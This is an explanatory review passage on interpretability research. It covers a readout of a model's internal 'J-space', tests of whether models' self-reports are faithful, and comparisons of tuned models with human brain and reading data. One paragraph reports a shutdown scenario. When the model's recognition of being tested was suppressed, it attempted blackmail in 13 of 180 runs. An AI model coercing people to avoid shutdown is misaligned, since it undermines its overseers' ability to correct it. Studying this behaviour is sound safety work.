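A model can use information without being able to report it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped *Spanish* for *French*, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

In another test, the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers had no effect. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had apparently been using the line length all along, but the length entered the J-space only when the researchers asked about it.

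In another example, the model correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, but the word "adjective" was absent from the readout. It appeared when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. This complicates any test that asks a model to explain itself, because the explanation may accurately report a state that didn't exist before the question.

The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. This had almost no effect on multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification or finding answers in a text, but the strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This supports the view that a model relies on its written reasoning for problems that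 need several steps, even if it does not mention a simple hint.

Researchers can also use the lens to test a model's stated reason. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email and discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". With these removed, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test had evidently contributed to its restraint, but only partly, because the model usually still refused on ethical grounds.

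The readout shows less about how a model carries out a step. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5's readout contained 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A model might well report these intermediate results correctly and still give a false account of how it added 4 and 17.

### Outside assessments

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in his commentary that he reproduced the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

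Nanda considers a simpler explanation of the two-step swaps. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for French things with one for capital cities, without first identifying France. Swapping *France* would then work because it changes the shared French direction. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But on some of Nanda's prompts for Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the explanation may hold there.

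Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single-token name and to produce many false positives. He recommends using it mainly to generate hypotheses. He also notes that it identifies what a model has stored rather than how the model computed it.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens the J-space to brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately, as opposed to activity that controls posture or breathing. In their commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, doubt that the network has the separate modules that such a workspace would connect. The swaps would still be informative about the model's explanations even if this analogy failed.

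### What post-training adds

The base model already had a J-space, but post-training changed what appeared in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave both versions of a model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and no longer felt pain. While the post-trained model was still reading the message, its readout contained *safe* when the dose was 1,000 milligrams and *dangerous* when it was 8,000. The base model's readout contained words such as *pain* and *feels* for both doses.

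Both models replied sympathetically to nine messages that mentioned a bereavement, but words such as *sorry* and *grief* were more prominent inside the post-trained model before the reply began. The sample is small, and the researchers chose which words to look for. The comparison also covers all of post-training, not just preference training.

Some of the new content never appeared in the text. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made its answer begin with the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. Its readout strongly featured the word *BUT*, much more than the base model's did. When the researchers instead made it begin with a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. The arguments for the rejected option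 were readable, but they can't have been the reason for the choice, because the researchers had made it. In experiments on choice blindness, people sometimes similarly defend a choice that someone has secretly switched.

A more speculative result comes from telling the models not to think about a concept while they copied an unrelated sentence. The concept usually appeared in both versions' readouts anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's, but never when the instruction was to think about the concept. These words may reflect the post-trained model's detection that it had failed to follow the instruction, but the researchers acknowledge that they could be a response to the instruction itself.

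### Training a model on its explanations

If the model reasons with things it is ready to say, training it to say something different might change its reasoning. The researchers tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. They let the model start each task, interrupted it at a random turn, and added a question, such as what the most honest action would be, with an answer based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Fine-tuning rewarded only the tokens of that answer.

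Afterwards, the model behaved better on tasks where nobody interrupted it. Words such as *honest* and *integrity* appeared in its J-space during those tasks, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

This is direct evidence that training a model on the text of an explanation can change its internal state and behaviour, here to match the text more closely. But the answers concerned principles that the model could apply to its next action. Training a model to explain carrying in addition might improve only its explanations, since it could still get the right sums by a different, efficient method.

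### Reporting an implanted thought

Another way to test self-reports is to create the internal state that the model has to report. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They added the direction for a word, such as *lightning*, to its activations while it read the question. They also started its answer with a claim that it had detected something, so it only had to name the thought.

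The model named the implanted concept in most trials. When the concept was *lightning*, the model did not produce the word until its answer called for naming the thought, which suggests that the implant did more than make the model output a word. Adding the part of a concept outside the J-space rarely led the model to name it, even at several times the strength.

The researchers also switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that most strongly carry J-space content between positions. The success rate dropped from 54% to 9%, but switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower it. The model's report therefore seems to depend on a specific route from the implanted state to the answer.

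Naming an implanted concept correctly doesn't show that the model can tell whether someone has implanted one. Its answer already included a claim of detection, so it couldn't say that it noticed nothing. Measuring false alarms requires trials without an implant in which the model can say no. If it claimed to detect something in 54% of trials with an implant and 2% without, d′ would be about 2.2. If it did so in 54% of both, d′ would be zero, and its claims would not indicate whether a concept had been implanted, even if it often named the right concept when there was one.

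When nothing was implanted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". This was false as a report of an implanted thought, but *elephant* had been among the top words in the model's readout while it read the question. The model apparently named something active in its own state and attributed it to an implant because the prepared answer required it to.

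## Whether human-like output comes with human-like processing

Claude 3.5 Haiku explains addition using the method taught in school, but it adds by a different method. Similarly, a model might write text that people like without processing text as people do. To check, researchers give people and models the same texts and compare data from the people with the model's activations or word probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

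### Brain recordings and reading times

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by several seconds. Volunteers read or hear a text in the scanner, and the model processes the same text. Researchers then fit a linear formula that predicts the response at each point in the brain from the activations h of one layer:

predicted response = w(1) × h(1) + w(2) × h(2) + ...

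They fit the weights w to part of the recordings and test the formula on the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and real responses.

The second measure uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context. In base 2, a word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal, but also on long and rare words. Researchers therefore predict reading times from length, frequency and the preceding words, then add the current word's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves.

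### The first comparisons

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared 8 language models with 17 instruction-tuned versions. The tuning was mostly SFT on requests and answers, and only one version also had RLHF. Tuning raised the average brain score by 6.2% on recordings from small groups of people. The absolute changes were small. For example, LLaMA-13B scored 0.220 and its tuned version, Vicuna-13B, scored 0.229.

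A control version of LLaMA-7B was fine-tuned on the same examples with the instructions removed. Its brain score also rose, but by less, so part of the gain came from the additional text. There was no matching gain in the fit to 179 people's reading times, which instruction tuning left unchanged or made worse in half of the models.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) studied reading times in more detail in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, using one dataset from eye tracking and one in which people pressed a button to see each word. The table gives the contribution of surprisal for some of their models, where higher is better.

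| Model | Eye-tracking, before → after tuning | Button presses, before → after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 9.93 → 8.91 | 6.45 → 5.83 |

The paper concludes that tuned models are often worse at simulating readers. But on surprisal alone, the tuned model did better in 8 of 14 comparisons. It did worse in a majority, 19 of 34, only when the count includes two measures of how uncertain the model is about the next word.

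Their other finding is better supported. Among base models, the worse a model predicted the next word, the better it fit human reading. Tuning usually made models worse at prediction, but in 32 of 34 cases the tuned model fit human reading less well than expected for a base model that predicted equally badly.

Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that RLHF does more harm than SFT, because the Falcon models had only SFT and mostly improved. But a version of GPT-3.5 with only SFT also scored lower than GPT-3 on both datasets, so their explanation is little more than a guess.

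### Conflicting brain results

Later work hasn't settled whether tuning improves brain prediction. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) reports that models with alignment training resembled fMRI signals more than their pretrained versions did. In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit in a public dataset of brain activity and eye movements from about 50 people reading five science articles. Larger models predicted both measures better, but tuned models did no better than base models of the same size. The result was the same for people listening to a Chinese audiobook.

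When the listeners answered questions about the audiobook, tuning lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.219 to 0.211 but raised that of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.243 to 0.259.

In their main analyses, Gao and colleagues used attention patterns, meaning how strongly each word draws on each earlier word, whereas Aw and colleagues used activations. Tuning could change the information that attention carries without changing attention patterns, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The task may also matter. Nastase (2025), in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, a commentary on Gao's experiment, leaves open whether instruction tuning helps with particular kinds of language task. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025), which compared models that process video with brain recordings of people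 watching films, reports better brain prediction after instruction tuning. The tuned and untuned versions both received the instruction to describe the video.

Averaging over the whole brain can also hide changes. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) specialised three models in each of six areas, such as numbers or social life, in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. The specialised versions tended to predict activity in the matching brain regions better than the other versions. This pattern appeared in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset and was significant in 12, while overall prediction of brain activity hardly changed.

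Half of those combinations involved no training, only an instruction to focus on the area. An instruction can therefore change how well a model predicts brain activity even when its weights stay the same.

### Reading times at different layers

Reading-time studies usually take surprisal from the model's final output. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used the logit lens to calculate it at every layer of 21 base models. For one collection of stories, surprisal from early layers predicted button-press times much better than surprisal from late ones, with an average score of 23.6 for the first fifth of the layers and 7.1 for the last fifth. Late layers did better in a slower task, where people had to choose which of two words continued the sentence, with a score of 31.8 for the last fifth and 1.6 for the first.

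So a large model can contain word predictions that fit readers well even when its final ones don't. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that this analysis picked the best layer for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data, which makes the best layers look somewhat better than they are. The study also included no tuned models. If tuning mainly affected the late layers, it could worsen the fit of the final predictions and leave the earlier, more human-like ones intact, but nobody has shown this for these models.

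Large models probably fit human reading data poorly because they give low surprisal to rare words that slow people down. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) describes earlier work in which larger models were better at predicting these words. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the models that best predict reading times behave like n-gram models, which predict a word from only the few before it.

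According to the title of the fMRI paper, surprisal from larger models also predicts brain data worse, even though their activations usually predict it better. The early disagreement between brain scores and reading times may therefore be due more to using activations for one and probabilities for the other than to a difference between brains and behaviour.

### Human choices and Centaur

The broadest behavioural comparison is in Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, has almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments, written out as text. In one task, people press one key if a string such as "bunkpunk" is an English word and another if it isn't. The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the key the person pressed.

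Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, both small by the usual conventions. But the difference has grown from 0.02 for Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while base models have become more human-like.

Less varied output could explain some of this. Suppose 80% of people reject "bunkpunk". A model that gives rejection a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.93, although both make the same best guess. If post-training only made models more certain, their best guesses would match people's as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that they matched less often, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. The gap was largest in reasoning and language tasks. In reasoning, a model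 trained to be right will stop making the mistakes people make.

Fine-tuning a model to predict human choices can also make its own choices more human-like. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in *Nature*, introduced Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In the later tests by Binz and colleagues, Centaur predicted people's choices better on tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

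The *Nature* paper also claims that Centaur's internal representations became more aligned with human brain activity after fine-tuning. One of its two brain analyses used recordings of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. That analysis was mainly meant to support the more modest claim that Centaur kept its ability to predict brain activity outside the experiments.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts choices but doubt that it explains them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no cognitive mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that if only outputs are compared, a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one would count as equivalent. It also argues that the resemblance between artificial networks and the brain does not solve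 this problem, because the two differ fundamentally.

Despite these objections, a psychologist could still use Centaur to estimate how people will respond in a new experiment, much as a forecaster can use a statistical weather model that contains no physics. But the objections are reasons not to treat Centaur's accuracy as evidence of how people, or Centaur itself, make choices.

### The same sum from a person and a calculator

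A person and a calculator both add 47 and 38 and get 85. The person adds 7 and 8, writes down 5 and carries 1. The calculator may work in binary, where 85 is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. Even if they agreed on every sum, their answers wouldn't show that they used the same method.

Their mistakes would reveal more. A person who forgets the carry gets 75, whereas a calculator that loses the binary digit for 16 gets 69. Timing could also help, since a carry would probably slow the person down but not the calculator.

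However, a model can copy even human reading times. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) fine-tuned a model to state how long people spend on each word, and its estimates accounted for close to 60% of the variation in one eye-tracking dataset. The model writes these times as text, so it can produce them without having difficulty with the words that slow people down.

Internal measurements can mislead in a similar way. If a brain region's activity were proportional to the answer to a sum, a linear formula could predict it perfectly from the calculator's seven binary digits, because multiplying them by 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adding the results gives the answer. The person and the calculator both represent the answer, but the perfect prediction doesn't show how either one carries digits.

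### Why a linear fit can improve

In language, the shared content could be the meaning of words. Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to sentences about food, and fine-tuning helps a model distinguish edible plants from other plants. The model's activations will then predict that region's responses better, even if the model combines words into sentences the same way as before.

World knowledge could have the same effect. Aw and colleagues found that brain scores correlated strongly (0.81) with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and they suggest that better representations of world knowledge explain the gain from tuning. But brain scores correlated even more strongly with model size (0.95). Larger models contain more world knowledge and differ in many other ways, so the MMLU correlation can't isolate the effect of knowledge. Instruction tuning may also raise test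 scores by training a model to handle exam questions, without adding knowledge.

*From Language to Cognition* (2025) casts some doubt on the knowledge explanation. It concludes that formal aspects of language, such as grammar, model the brain's language network better than functional aspects, which include knowledge and reasoning. Whichever explanation is right, a higher score would show that the activations contain more of the information reflected in brain responses, but not that the model and the reader obtained it by the same steps.

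### Evidence for a stronger claim

Texts are most informative when different ways of reading them lead to different difficulties. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". Language models also assign high surprisal to such words, but the delays predicted from surprisal are much smaller than people's actual delays. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on sentences of this kind brought the predicted delays much closer to people's on new examples. The fine-tuning also corrected the predicted order of difficulty of three constructions and improved predictions for ordinary reading, but it made the models somewhat worse at general word prediction and grammar.

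This is better evidence than a match on ordinary text alone, because the model also reproduces a characteristic human difficulty. But because the researchers chose the training sentences for this purpose, the model could have learned the right delays without re-reading or revising as people do.

Another test is whether models and people process text in a similar order. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that early layers fit fast human responses and later layers fit slower ones. This result is suggestive, but it would be more convincing if the layers that fit best on one set of texts also predicted the timing of human responses on another.

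Interventions can test whether the shared information matters. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models trained to predict brain activity less well did worse on language tests than control models that kept this ability, while models trained to predict it better outperformed the controls. The information that predicts brain activity therefore seems useful for language, though a model and a person could still use it differently.

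A stronger test would be to intervene on people and models in parallel. Readers who have to remember a list of digits may lose track of who did what in long sentences. Researchers could restrict how much a model carries forward from earlier words and check whether it fails on the same sentences, in the same way, and not on others. To learn how rewarding readable answers affects this similarity, they would have to repeat the test on the same model before and after preference training, with SFT held constant. The brain and reading-time comparisons so far mostly concern SFT or don't separate its effects from those of preference training.
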